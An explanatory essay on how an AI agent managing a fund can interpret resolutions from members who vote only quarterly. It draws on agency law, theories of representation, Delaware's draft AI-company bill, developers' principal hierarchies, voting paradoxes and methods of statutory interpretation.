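# How an AI Agent Should Serve a Group That Decides Only by Periodic Votes

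## Who the agent serves, and how the group speaks

Many groups own property together and decide by voting what to do with it. Shareholders elect a company's board and vote on mergers. Members of a cooperative, such as a credit union or a farmers' marketing association, vote at a yearly meeting. Members of a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group that holds assets and makes decisions through software on a blockchain, vote online, usually with tokens. The voting takes an afternoon or a few days. For the rest of the year, a board, a manager, a committee, or an AI system runs the assets for the group. An AI system can move money and sign contracts at any hour, but the group can instruct it only during a vote.

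### Principals, agents and mandates

An agent acts for another person or group, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), the standard summary of US agency law, adds that the agent acts subject to the principal's control and that both have agreed to the arrangement. The agent's mandate is what the principal has authorized it to do. For a group that votes, the mandate consists of its standing rules and its resolutions, the texts it has adopted by vote.

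Suppose three sisters inherit a house and hire a manager to look after it, and each sister may give the manager orders. Ana tells the manager to sell the house, Bea says to rent it out, and Carla says to leave it empty. The manager has three principals whose orders conflict, and must obey the eldest, refuse to act, or ask the sisters to settle it themselves.

Suppose the sisters agreed at the start to decide by majority, and they vote two to one to rent. The manager now has one order from one principal, the sisters as a group. If Carla writes the next morning that the house must stay empty, she is giving an opinion, and a manager who obeyed her would be disobeying the principal, even though she is a third of it. This would still be true if Ana wrote separately to agree with her, because two letters are not a vote. English company law makes an exception when every shareholder entitled to vote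 agrees informally (the *Duomatic* principle, named after a 1969 case). Three sisters might all agree in this way, but a thousand investors almost never will.

The sisters who vote are a collective principal, meaning a group that instructs its agent only through a joint decision. When several principals each give their own orders, the agent can see where they conflict. A collective principal settles its disagreements by voting, or appears to, but they return when the adopted text turns out to be vague.

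### From proposal to execution

In a company, the board usually decides what goes to a vote. Delaware's corporation statute requires the board to give shareholders 10 to 60 days' notice of a meeting. The votes count only if enough shares take part. This minimum, called the quorum, is a majority of the voting shares unless the company's own rules lower it, to no less than a third. Most shares carry one vote each, and most shareholders vote in advance by proxy. The officers then carry out what the shareholders decided. Shareholders decide rather little this way, because the statute puts the board in charge of the business.

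Under the principles that the International Cooperative Alliance adopted in 1995, members of an ordinary cooperative have equal votes, whether they have invested $50 or $50,000.

A DAO writes the procedure into software. Many copied the design of Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of Compound's governance token, a tradable unit that carries voting weight, could make a proposal if they had enough tokens behind them. The proposal passed if a majority approved and at least 400,000 of the 10 million tokens voted in favor. For several years, a successful proposal took at least a week: two days for review, three days of voting, and two days in a timelock, a fixed delay before execution that gives holders who dislike the result time to withdraw their money.

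DAOs differ most from the older forms in how they execute decisions. A proposal like Compound's is code that runs once the timelock ends, so nobody has to work out what the voters meant. But DAOs also vote on proposals in plain language ("fund a marketing team", "diversify the treasury"), and someone has to turn those into actions, as a company's officers do.

### A fund that votes every three months

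Suppose a fund has 1,000 members and 100,000 units, with one vote per unit. The members vote every three months. Voting stays open for a week, the quorum is 20 percent of the units, and a resolution takes effect after a two-day timelock. An AI agent manages the fund's reserve, the money set aside for bad times. In January the members adopted a resolution that only requires the agent to keep the reserve "in safe assets".

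Suppose that holders of 30,000 units voted in January, 18,000 of them in favor. Turnout, the share of voting weight that members cast, was 30 percent, comfortably above the quorum. The resolution won 60 percent of the votes cast. So holders of 18 percent of the fund wrote the agent's instructions, holders of 12 percent opposed them, and holders of the other 70 percent said nothing. (If a few members own most of the units, the 18 percent may be two or three people.)

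A bank holds a third of the reserve, and in January nearly everyone would have called a deposit there safe. In February the bank reports heavy losses. The next vote is in April. The agent receives messages about the deposit, none of them from its principal. Some members demand that it move the money, and others write that moving it now would incur a penalty for early withdrawal. A few members have an AI delegate that casts their vote, and these delegates write too.

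### Delegate or trustee

Political theorists know this gap from parliaments, where people vote every few years and their representatives act every week. In 1774 Bristol elected Henry Cruger and Edmund Burke to the British Parliament. Cruger had told the voters that he would follow their instructions, but Burke told them that he would not. Burke argued in his speech that a representative should listen hard to the voters but owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Cruger was describing a delegate, who does what the voters have told him to do, while Burke was describing a trustee, who does what he judges to be good for them.

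Part of Burke's case applies to the fund, because the agent in February has news that the voters in January lacked, just as a representative in London learned things that the voters in Bristol did not know. Another part applies poorly, because Burke described Parliament as a deliberative assembly where members from all over the country argue their way to a common interest, and the fund's agent argues with nobody. Burke also had to face the voters again, and in 1780 he gave up the contest for Bristol when it became clear he would lose. The fund's members can dismiss their agent too, but not before April.

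A plainer defect of the delegate's stance here is that it requires instructions. The phrase "safe assets" does not settle whether a delegate should leave a troubled bank, so the agent has to interpret the phrase whether it keeps the deposit or moves it.

Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that each side of the old quarrel was half right. A representative who never acts on independent judgment is a mere tool, and one who constantly defies the people no longer represents them. On Pitkin's account, to represent people is to act in their interest and in a way that responds to them. People's interests and wishes will normally agree, and a representative who departs from their wishes owes them a good explanation. This standard is useful for the fund's agent but harder to apply, because the fund as a body can object only four times a year, while Pitkin's representative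 can find out fairly easily that the voters object.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau would have distrusted this arrangement. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that the English think they are free, but are free only while they are electing members of Parliament and are slaves afterwards. In the same chapter, he allowed that a people can and should have others carry out its laws, though not make them, so the remark is not the attack on all representation that people quote it as. By that test, the agent may buy treasury bills under the January resolution, but it risks making the law itself when it decides what "safe" means, because at some point interpreting a resolution becomes writing one. Nobody has drawn that line precisely, and an agent that avoids all such interpretation will leave the money in the bank.

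### Delaware's company with an AI manager

Until recently, this question was about human managers. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco store where an AI agent called Luna handles inventory, prices and hiring. The store opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a law that would let such an agent manage a company in its own right.

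*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft dated June 2, written for the Delaware General Assembly. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, and allow it only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised 30-month trial. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Its manager is an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The manager runs the business and must follow the company's operating agreement and document every action in a signed record.

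Formally, the AI manager is the agent of the company, but in practice one owner, whom the draft calls the member, decides what the company is for. The member chooses the AI agent, files a "reasonably detailed" statement of the company's purpose, can amend that statement at any time, and can dissolve the company. The draft requires exactly one member and does not let the operating agreement authorize a second.

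Under the draft's general definition, a member could be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company (LLC). The sandbox rules are narrower. Only an entity organized in Delaware may apply, and the draft excludes individuals from the term "entity". The first AICs would therefore all belong to organizations, which often have many owners. The member designates a "member representative", an individual who acts on its behalf. This person serves largely as a point of contact, for example to receive court papers. The draft has no rule on how a member with many owners chooses its representative, or on what the representative should do when the owners disagree.

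The draft thus assumes a principal that speaks as a single party. The example fund could still take part if its 1,000 members formed a Delaware LLC and the LLC became the sole member of an AIC. The LLC's own rules would govern the quarterly vote, and an individual would pass the result on to the AIC in a signed record. A DAO with no legal form, or with one from another state, would also have to set up a Delaware entity first.

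Two provisions would be hard on a member that speaks four times a year:

- If the company loses its AI manager, the member must designate a new one within 30 days and must run the business itself in the meantime. After 30 days without an AI agent, a court may dissolve the company. A group that votes every three months cannot count on meeting that deadline with a vote, so it would need an officer with standing authority to choose.
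- The member normally has no liability for the company's debts. It loses that protection if it allowed business that it "knew or should have known" fell outside the stated purpose. The draft leaves open what a thousand people knew in February. A court would probably look to what the LLC's officers knew.

In both cases a human officer ends up speaking for the group between votes, the job the AI agent might have seemed to make unnecessary.

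Having a single member does serve a purpose. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that a recognizable legal identity gives courts a defined party to hold responsible and order to pay damages. (John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the private side of the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.) One member with a duty to keep the company funded is much easier to pursue than a crowd.

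Public debate over the draft has focused more on that liability shield than on who instructs the agent. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive to take part. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On October 26, James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. As of November 19, Quinn reported, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need three-fifths of each house to pass.

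### Whose instructions the developers' rules count

An AI agent also comes with rules from the company that trained it. Anthropic published the rules for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), in January 2026. The document defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three types are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals who build on Claude, usually by writing its standing instructions) and users (those who talk to it). Anthropic generally gets the most trust, then operators, then users, though the order is not strict. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of person or organization they are.

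Under this scheme, oddly, a vote of the fund binds the agent only because an operator has told the agent to follow votes. The operator is whoever writes the agent's standing instructions, perhaps an officer or a contractor. A member who messages the agent is, at most, a user. The January resolution may not come from a principal at all. If the agent fetches the text from the fund's voting page, the text is what Askell and colleagues call a conversational input, a class that includes documents, search results and the output of software tools. They want Claude to treat instructions in such material as information that it has no duty to obey, which is a sensible defense against commands that a stranger has planted in a web page.

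Some of the guidance would help in February. Claude should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and look for the goal behind it. In situations an operator didn't foresee, Claude should consider what the operator would most plausibly want. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask, which is good advice when the principal can answer. When operators and users conflict, Askell and colleagues have Claude lean toward the operator, with exceptions that protect users: an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against their basic interests. The fund's members would have that protection as users, but it wouldn't give them any say in instructing the agent. The document's section on principals has no rule for a principal made up of voters.

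OpenAI also ranks instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) directs models to follow a "chain of command". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain includes the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and a model should follow it even when some people might disagree. Such a chain can settle a dispute between a developer and a user, but not one among a thousand members of equal rank, because it ranks people and does not count their votes.

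Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as these documents intend, so the documents are better evidence of what the developers planned for than of what an agent would do. The developers planned for a business that deploys a model and a person who talks to it. A fund that wants its votes to count has to specify in the operator's instructions where the agent will find the official result, what majority and quorum make it valid, and that a message from one member, however many units that member holds, does not change it.

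## Whether a group of voters has a single will

The fund's "safe assets" resolution passed in January by 18,000 units to 12,000, with 70,000 not voting. When the bank reports its losses in February, the question of what the group wants done with the deposit has an answer only if the group wants something beyond the words it adopted. Scholars of voting and of law have argued for decades over whether groups ever do.

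### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

A "yes" counts the same whether the member would quit the fund over the issue or barely thought about it. The tally would be the same even if the 12,000 opponents feared for their savings and the 18,000 supporters only mildly liked the wording.

The tally also omits members' reasons. One member may have voted yes to get the reserve out of banks and another to keep it there, because each considers their own preference the safe one. Doerfler's *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (2017) gives a more cynical case, in which one legislator supports a policy because it will work and a colleague supports it because it won't work but will look like action.

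Members could choose only between this resolution and no resolution, so a member who wanted the whole reserve in treasury bills could not vote for that. They might have voted yes because they preferred a loose rule to none, or no because they hoped for a stricter text in April.

In DAOs, a majority of token holders usually abstain, according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025). *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), a paper on measuring how concentrated power in a DAO is, attributes this partly to many holders having too little at stake to bother. But members may also abstain because they are content, uninformed, or convinced the result is settled. So the agent cannot count the 70,000 units as either consent or opposition.

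A lopsided result is not much more informative. Formal votes on DAO proposals often have lopsided results, which *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) treats as a puzzle. Ninety-five percent in favor may mean that nearly everyone agreed, or that opponents expected to lose and didn't vote.

### Three blocs that go in a circle

Majority rule is hard to fault when there are two options, but problems arise when there are more. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

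Suppose the 30,000 units that voted in January belong to three blocs, and the reserve can go into treasury bills, deposits at local banks, or loans to businesses. The cautious bloc wants safety. The local bloc wants the money to stay in the region, preferably in bank deposits. The yield bloc wants the highest return, and bills currently pay more than deposits.

| Bloc | Units | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
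|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12,000 | Bills | Deposits | Loans |
| Local | 10,000 | Deposits | Loans | Bills |
| Yield | 8,000 | Loans | Bills | Deposits |

When the options are put to the vote in pairs, bills beat deposits by 20,000 to 10,000, because the cautious and yield blocs both prefer them. Deposits beat loans by 22,000 to 8,000. Loans beat bills by 18,000 to 12,000, even though the first two results suggest that bills should win. So whichever option the agent buys, a majority would prefer a different one.

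An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published this paradox in 1785. There is no such option here, although each bloc knows exactly what it wants, so the result depends on the order of voting. If everyone votes honestly, the option introduced last wins. If the members first choose between bills and deposits and then put the winner against loans, they end up with loans. If they start with deposits and loans, they end up with bills.

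Loans beat bills by the same margin by which the January resolution passed. If the ballot had asked only whether to replace bills with loans, the agent would have seen a clear instruction to lend, and the tally would not have shown that 22,000 of the 30,000 units preferred deposits to loans.

A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few conditions that look mild. The group ranking must not contain cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No single person may dictate the result. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how members rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports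 that some, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Others reply that we should not demand all of the conditions.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed how severe the problem can be, which Arrow's result does not establish. When proposals differ in several respects at once, such as how much to lend, for how long and at what rate, a chain of majority votes leads from almost any proposal to almost any other, except under very restrictive conditions. The chain can even end at a proposal that every voter likes less than some alternative. Someone who knew the members' preferences and controlled the order of votes could steer the fund to nearly any loan policy.

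This result concerns what is possible, and later work makes it less alarming. In *Limits on Agenda Control* (1989), Feld, Grofman and Miller found that moving a group toward the center of its members' views is much easier than moving it away, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the middle.

Cycles also seem to be rare in elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined ranked ballots and found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only about 74 percent of 22,309 internet polls. A missing winner can also mean a tie. The gap may exist because candidates for office tend to line up from left to right, while an internet poll can be about anything. A choice among bills, deposits and loans could resemble either an election or an internet poll.

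The fund's own records would not settle the matter. Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey objected that real legislatures are far more stable than the theory predicts, and Saul Levmore replied that cycles can be common but unseen because earlier stages of the process resolve them. In a group that votes on one proposal at a time, a cycle would look like a change of mind. The group might choose loans in January, deposits in April and bills in July, even though no member's opinion had changed.

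The linguist Timothy Grinsell has pointed out that one person's rankings can also form a cycle when a word combines several criteria, as "healthy" and "safe" do. A treasurer who ranks three assets for safety by risk of default, protection against inflation, and how quickly the fund can get its money back may find that each asset loses to another on two of the three criteria. Yet people readily attribute intentions to treasurers. If Grinsell is right, the possibility of a cycle does not show that a group has no intentions, although it does show that the group's choice may depend heavily on the order in which questions are put to a vote.

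### Agreeing on the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Cycles concern preferences. A group can also contradict itself in its judgments of fact, even with only yes-or-no questions.

Suppose all members agree that the fund should lend to a business if and only if the fund has more in reserve than it needs and the borrower is sound. Three blocs, each holding 10,000 units, consider a loan.

| Bloc | Is the reserve too large? | Is the borrower sound? | Should the fund lend? |
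|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's views are consistent. The group holds, by 20,000 to 10,000, that the reserve is too large and, by the same margin, that the borrower is sound. Under the group's own rule, these two judgments require it to make the loan, but it refuses, again by 20,000 to 10,000.

Lawyers first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. One majority can find that a contract existed and a different majority can find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one judge in three holds the defendant liable. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) named the general problem the discursive dilemma. In one of their cases, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay raise to buy a safety device. They ask whether the danger is serious,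 whether the device works, and whether they can bear the cost. Each worker answers no to a different question, so each premise has the support of two workers, but all three oppose the purchase.

List and Pettit proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, weighs members equally, and settles each question in the same way, based only on the members' views on that question.

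The votes can happen months apart. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defense spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut everything else. Votes spread out like this are more dangerous for an agent that acts between them. Suppose the fund resolves in January that its reserve is too large and in April that a certain borrower is sound. An agent that combines the two resolutions in May and lends the money has reasoned correctly from what the group decided, but two-thirds of the voting units oppose the loan.

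Every way out has a price:

- The group can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. Here the fund would lend. The members must first agree which questions are the premises, and one person's premise may be another's conclusion.
- It can authorize someone to reconcile its judgments, which gives that person more say than the others. List and Pettit observe that company directors implicitly have this power, subject to a revolt by shareholders.
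- It can require a larger majority. With *k* questions, more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes is enough to prevent contradictions. For the three questions about the loan, the threshold is more than two-thirds. Each majority in the table is exactly two-thirds, so the fund would contradict itself nowhere and have no view on anything.

### When the problem shrinks

The three blocs' votes formed a cycle because each bloc judged the reserve by a different standard. Suppose instead that the only question is what share of the reserve to lend. The cautious bloc wants to lend nothing, the local bloc 10 percent, and the yield bloc 30 percent. Suppose also that each bloc likes a share less the further it is from the bloc's favorite, in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

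When the 30,000 units are ordered by their favorite share, from lowest to highest, the middle two, numbers 15,000 and 15,001, both belong to the local bloc. Its favorite, 10 percent, beats zero by 18,000 to 12,000, because the yield bloc also prefers it to zero. It beats 30 percent by 22,000 to 8,000, because the cautious bloc also prefers it to 30. No other share can beat it either. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favorite wins. (An even number can produce ties.) When votes are counted by unit, the median voter is the owner of the middle unit, not the middle member, so a member who owns more than half of the units cast is the median voter.

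On such a question, the agent could say with some justification that the group wants to lend 10 percent, even if the ballot never offered that figure. But it would need to know the members' favorite shares, and a yes-or-no vote does not reveal them. Suppose the fund lends nothing now and the ballot proposes 30 percent. The local bloc's favorite share is closer to zero than to 30, so the proposal fails by 22,000 to 8,000. The agent would be wrong to conclude that the members oppose lending, because 18,000 of the 30,000 units would have voted for 10 percent.

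A similar condition prevents the discursive dilemma. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority judgments are consistent if the members can be lined up in a row so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side and those who answer no are all on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question. Blocs X, Y and Z cannot be lined up this way because a row has only two ends and all three blocs would have to be at an end, Z because of the question about the reserve, Y because of the question about the borrower, and X because of the question about the loan.

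Members may come closer to such an order by talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people closer to arranging the options along the same line, even when they still disagree about which point on it is best. Members could also give the agent more information by grading each option as good, acceptable or poor. If the group then ranks options by their median grade, the ranking cannot cycle. Arrow's result does not apply to grades because they contain information that rankings lack, but the group's ranking means little unless members use the words in roughly the same way.

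Procedure can do some of the work as well. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, responded to the chaos results by having members vote on one attribute at a time. The fund could decide first how much to lend and then for how long, with a median voter on each question, and the result would hold still. It would hold still partly because of the rule, however, and a different division of the questions could produce a different result. So when an agent studies a stable outcome, it is looking at the members' preferences and at the choices of whoever wrote the ballot, mixed together. (An agent that drafts the ballot itself acquires some of that power.)

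### Can a group intend anything?

American courts often interpret a statute by asking what Congress intended. Political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It': Legislative Intent as Oxymoron" uses voting theory to challenge this practice. Doerfler recounts the argument in two parts. First, because majority preferences can cycle, nobody can tell the will of the majority from the maneuvers of those who set the agenda. Second, even when a majority does prefer a bill, its members have different reasons for supporting it, so they have no single intent.

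Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, surveys schools of legal thought that disagree about nearly everything else and finds that most of them share the skeptics' doubt. Max Radin, a legal realist, wrote in 1930 that the chance of several hundred legislators having the same specific situation in mind is "infinitesimally small". Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who wanted judges to read statutes by their purpose, also thought that in hard cases the legislature almost certainly had no intention about the point at issue.

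Ronald Dworkin asked whose intentions count and how to combine them, and more evidence would not answer that question. Suppose the agent could read the minds of January's supporters. Holders of 8,000 units took "safe" to mean government debt, holders of 6,000 took it to include any insured deposit, and holders of 4,000 took it to mean whatever the fund already owned. No group was large enough to pass the resolution alone, and the largest holds 8 percent of the fund. An average of the three would be an opinion that no member holds. Manning concludes that people cannot identify a legislature's intent as a plain fact, because they must first decide what should count as its decision, which is a choice about how government ought to work.

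Doerfler agrees that Congress has almost no intentions but thinks most skeptics have the wrong explanation. Matching individual intentions are not enough to give a group an intention. Two strangers who walk through a park side by side each intend to walk through it, but they are not taking a walk together. Matching intentions aren't necessary either, because when a company's general counsel decides to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle even if nobody else there has heard of the suit. For Doerfler, a group intends something when its members openly share the intention that "we" do it and try to coordinate, or when they share an intention to let someone else decide the matter. Companies delegate in this way. Congress lets committees and staff write bills, but its members have not agreed to be bound by what the writers meant, and they often contradict them during debate.

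Others think that Congress delegates more than this. *Good Intentions*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, defends the use of committee reports on the ground that most members are generalists who take their cue from committee experts when they vote. Feinstein (2024), in *Congress Is an It*, uses nine decades of congressional data to argue that Shepsle's slogan was once right but is now out of date. In today's Congress, the majority party chooses the people who write the explanatory documents for their loyalty to its positions and passes over those it doubts, so these writers speak for a cohesive coalition. On this view, whether a body has a readable intention depends on how it was organized at the time. This improves on arguing about groups in general, but it does not fully answer Doerfler's objection, since a committee chair can be a loyal member of a coalition that never agreed to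 adopt the chair's reading.

Richard Ekins, an Oxford legal philosopher, defends the idea of group intention without adding up individual intentions. As Manning summarizes his 2012 book, legislators adopt a procedure for choosing a plan, and the legislature intends the plan in the bill, which readers may expect to be as coherent as if one person had chosen it. Ekins had a well-ordered legislature in mind and doubted that Congress, with its many veto points, always meets that standard. List and Pettit likewise hold that a group can reason as a unit if it accepts one of the drawbacks listed above. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, Victoria Nourse dismisses "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups make decisions, and that looking for their intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions, which doesn't require imagining a group mind.

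### A company and a DAO

By Doerfler's test, an ordinary company has intentions. Its shareholders accepted an arrangement that puts the board in charge, and the board appoints officers. If the treasurer moves money out of a weak bank to protect the money, the company intends to protect it. The directors can also reconcile conflicting judgments, as List and Pettit require. But these intentions belong to the company rather than to its shareholders as a group. Shareholders voting on a merger are in much the same position as Congress, because they approve, for their own reasons, a text that others wrote. Shepsle's doubts apply fully to that vote, and Ekins could answer only that the merger agreement is a coherent plan and that the shareholders chose it.

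It is harder to attribute a single will to a DAO than to a company. A DAO does away with the board and the manager, as *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* points out, and so lacks the structure that lets a company intend things. Many DAOs let holders delegate their votes, but a delegate receives only voting weight, not the authority to settle what a resolution means. A delegate's opinion is also not good evidence of what the holders think. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation*, websites such as Tally let holders sort delegates by voting power, by the number of accounts behind them, or at random, but offer little help in finding one who shares their values.

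Ekins's account gives more support to the idea that a DAO has a single will. A proposal like Compound's goes to the vote as its author wrote it, without the amendments that can give a bill in Congress several competing aims, so the text is more likely to contain one plan. Under Feinstein's approach, if a steady coalition writes and passes most of a DAO's proposals, its forum posts are decent evidence of what the winners meant. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* suggests looking for such a coalition by grouping holders whose interests align across many votes. But this would tell the agent only what the coalition intended, and in January the winning side held just 18 percent of the fund.

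A DAO can vote to give itself the missing structure. If the fund elects a treasury committee and votes to make the committee's definition of "safe" binding, then on that subject the group intends what the committee intends, even by Doerfler's strict standard. If the members gave that role to the AI agent instead, whatever the agent decided would count as the group's intention. The agent could then no longer use that intention for guidance, because it would only be consulting its own opinion.

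### What the agent may still infer

Even if the skeptics are right and the fund has no will behind its resolutions, the agent can still draw some conclusions from them. Shepsle himself allowed "limited inferences" from the passage of a bill, namely that a majority preferred it to the status quo. Doerfler grants that members of Congress share the bare intention to enact a text if enough of them vote for it, and that definitions Congress has formally adopted are also its own. The January resolution therefore binds the agent whether or not any two supporters understood it the same way. The agent can also infer that the members who cast most of the units supported the resolution over having no such rule, though perhaps for tactical reasons, such as a trade of votes. If the members have adopted a definition of "safe" anywhere in their standing rules, the agent should use it.

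The agent must not infer that the group's rejection of a proposal also rules out a smaller one, that the group accepts whatever follows from two of its resolutions, that silence was approval, or that a large majority shows a strong wish. These limits apply even if Ekins or Nourse is right, because both defend the meaning of the decision the group made, and none of these inferences is about that decision.

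In February, then, the agent can be sure that it must keep the reserve in safe assets. It cannot conclude that the members wanted the money in this bank, although a third of the reserve was there when they voted and no member is on record as objecting. It also cannot conclude that they would accept the penalty for withdrawing it. Whether a deposit at a troubled bank is still a safe asset depends on how the agent should read the text, which the vote tally doesn't show.

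## How to read a resolution that has passed

In February the agent has to decide what to do with the deposit at the troubled bank, and a firm offers to sell it a token that represents a share in a money-market fund. The fund makes very short loans to governments and banks, and the firm aims to keep each token worth exactly one dollar. The token pays more than treasury bills, and owners can normally cash it in at any hour, although the firm may suspend withdrawals. The token did not exist in January, when the members voted to keep the reserve "in safe assets".

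Lawyers have three main ways to apply a text to something its adopters never saw. Textualists ask what the words ordinarily mean, intentionalists ask what the adopters had in mind, and purposivists ask what the measure was for. All of them start with the text, and they agree in easy cases, such as whether lottery tickets are safe assets (they are not).

### What the words ordinarily mean

A textualist asks how a reasonable reader in January would have understood "safe assets". They consult dictionaries, common usage, grammar, and the rest of the document, including any definition in the fund's standing rules, and disregard what the proposer privately hoped for.

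"Assets" is easy to interpret, because a general word covers things invented after the rule was written, as "vehicles" in an old park rule covers electric scooters. "Safe" is harder, but if it meant "very unlikely to lose value" in January, it still means that in February. The bank's losses have changed whether the deposit fits that description. An agent can therefore move the money without changing its reading of the text.

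The token might fit the description too. But "safe" can also suggest "proven", and a new token has no track record. Dictionary definitions of "safe" don't include how much risk a safe thing may carry.

Judges who get stuck here use canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner collected dozens of them in *Reading Law* (2012). *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turns ten of these into instructions for AI models. Under its general-terms canon, a model applies general language broadly, which favors the token, but under its omitted-case canon, the model does not stretch a rule to situations the wording leaves out, which counts against the token. This conflict illustrates the legal realist Karl Llewellyn's 1950 complaint that nearly every canon has an opposite.

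The general-terms canon fits better here, because the omitted-case canon applies only to matters the text does not cover, and whether the text covers the token is the point in dispute. But the general-terms canon does not help with "safe". The surplusage canon helps slightly, because every word should have some effect, so the agent cannot read "safe" so loosely that any asset qualifies.

Some textualists conclude that an unclear statute does not apply. *Legislative Intent* (McNollgast 1994) objects that people do not go to the trouble of passing a measure to change nothing. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast.) For the fund, that kind of textualism would mean carrying on as if the January vote had never happened.

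### What the supporters had in mind

None of the supporters can have been thinking of this token, so an intentionalist asks what they agreed on and whether they would have wanted the agreement to cover it. McNollgast compares a statute to a contract. Because the parties cannot foresee everything, a court fills a gap with what they would have agreed to if planning for the event had taken no effort. Skeptics doubt that voters share any intention, but McNollgast replies that a union's contract keeps its meaning even if a majority might have preferred another one that nobody put to them.

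Most of the evidence is what people said before the vote, and people say things for effect. McNollgast quotes U.S. Representative Heckler, who inserted remarks into the official record of a debate and admitted in those remarks to typing them back at the office.

McNollgast proposes separating useful statements from "cheap talk" by looking at who made them. A statement deserves weight if the speaker was pivotal, meaning that the measure needed their vote or cooperation, and if they stood to lose something by misleading the others. In Congress, the floor manager, who steers a bill through debate on behalf of its supporters, meets both conditions. A manager who gives false answers about a bill can lose the position and the trust of colleagues on later bills. An opponent of the bill doesn't run these risks, and neither does someone who comments after the vote.

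McNollgast thinks judges have made mistakes by ignoring this. In 1972 a federal court ruled that the Clean Air Act of 1970 forbade significant deterioration of the air in places where it was still clean. McNollgast traces the ruling to assurances from officials whom nobody could hold to their word, and to a Senate report that the judge quoted only in part.

McNollgast also shows how much a good statement is worth, with an example that fits the fund. Suppose the agent sees four possible meanings of "safe". It gives a 40 percent chance to meaning A, any asset with a steady price, and 20 percent to each of the others. One of those is meaning D, government debt only. Then it finds that a pivotal member asked the proposer about this before the vote, and the proposer answered that "safe" meant government debt only. If proposers in this position tell the truth nine times out of ten, Bayes' rule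 gives:

P(D | answer) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

The top line is the chance that D is right and the proposer gave this answer. The bottom line adds the chance of the same answer when D is wrong. The probability of meaning D rises from 20 to 69 percent, and that of A falls from 40 to about 15. This changes the decision, because the token qualifies under A but not under D (its fund also lends to banks).

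The result depends on the 0.9. If proposers' answers were no better than a coin toss, D would stay at 20 percent. If a second sponsor had given a different answer, each sponsor's reading would be more likely wrong than right.

What members did is better evidence of what a resolution means than what they say when asked. McNollgast argues that if a resolution's supporters rejected an amendment, nobody should later interpret the resolution as including that amendment's content.

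Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, reaches much of the same advice by a different route. She would drop the word "intent" and look for the decisions that a legislature made under its own rules. She offers five principles:

1. Learn the body's procedure before reading its debates.
2. Prefer later decisions about the text to earlier ones.
3. Prefer material that is specific to the question and close to the decision about the text, whatever type of document it is.
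4. Never cite the losing side as an authority on what the text means. No judge would cite a dissent as the opinion of the court.
5. Remember that procedure can make a text look ambiguous to outsiders when members would see no ambiguity.

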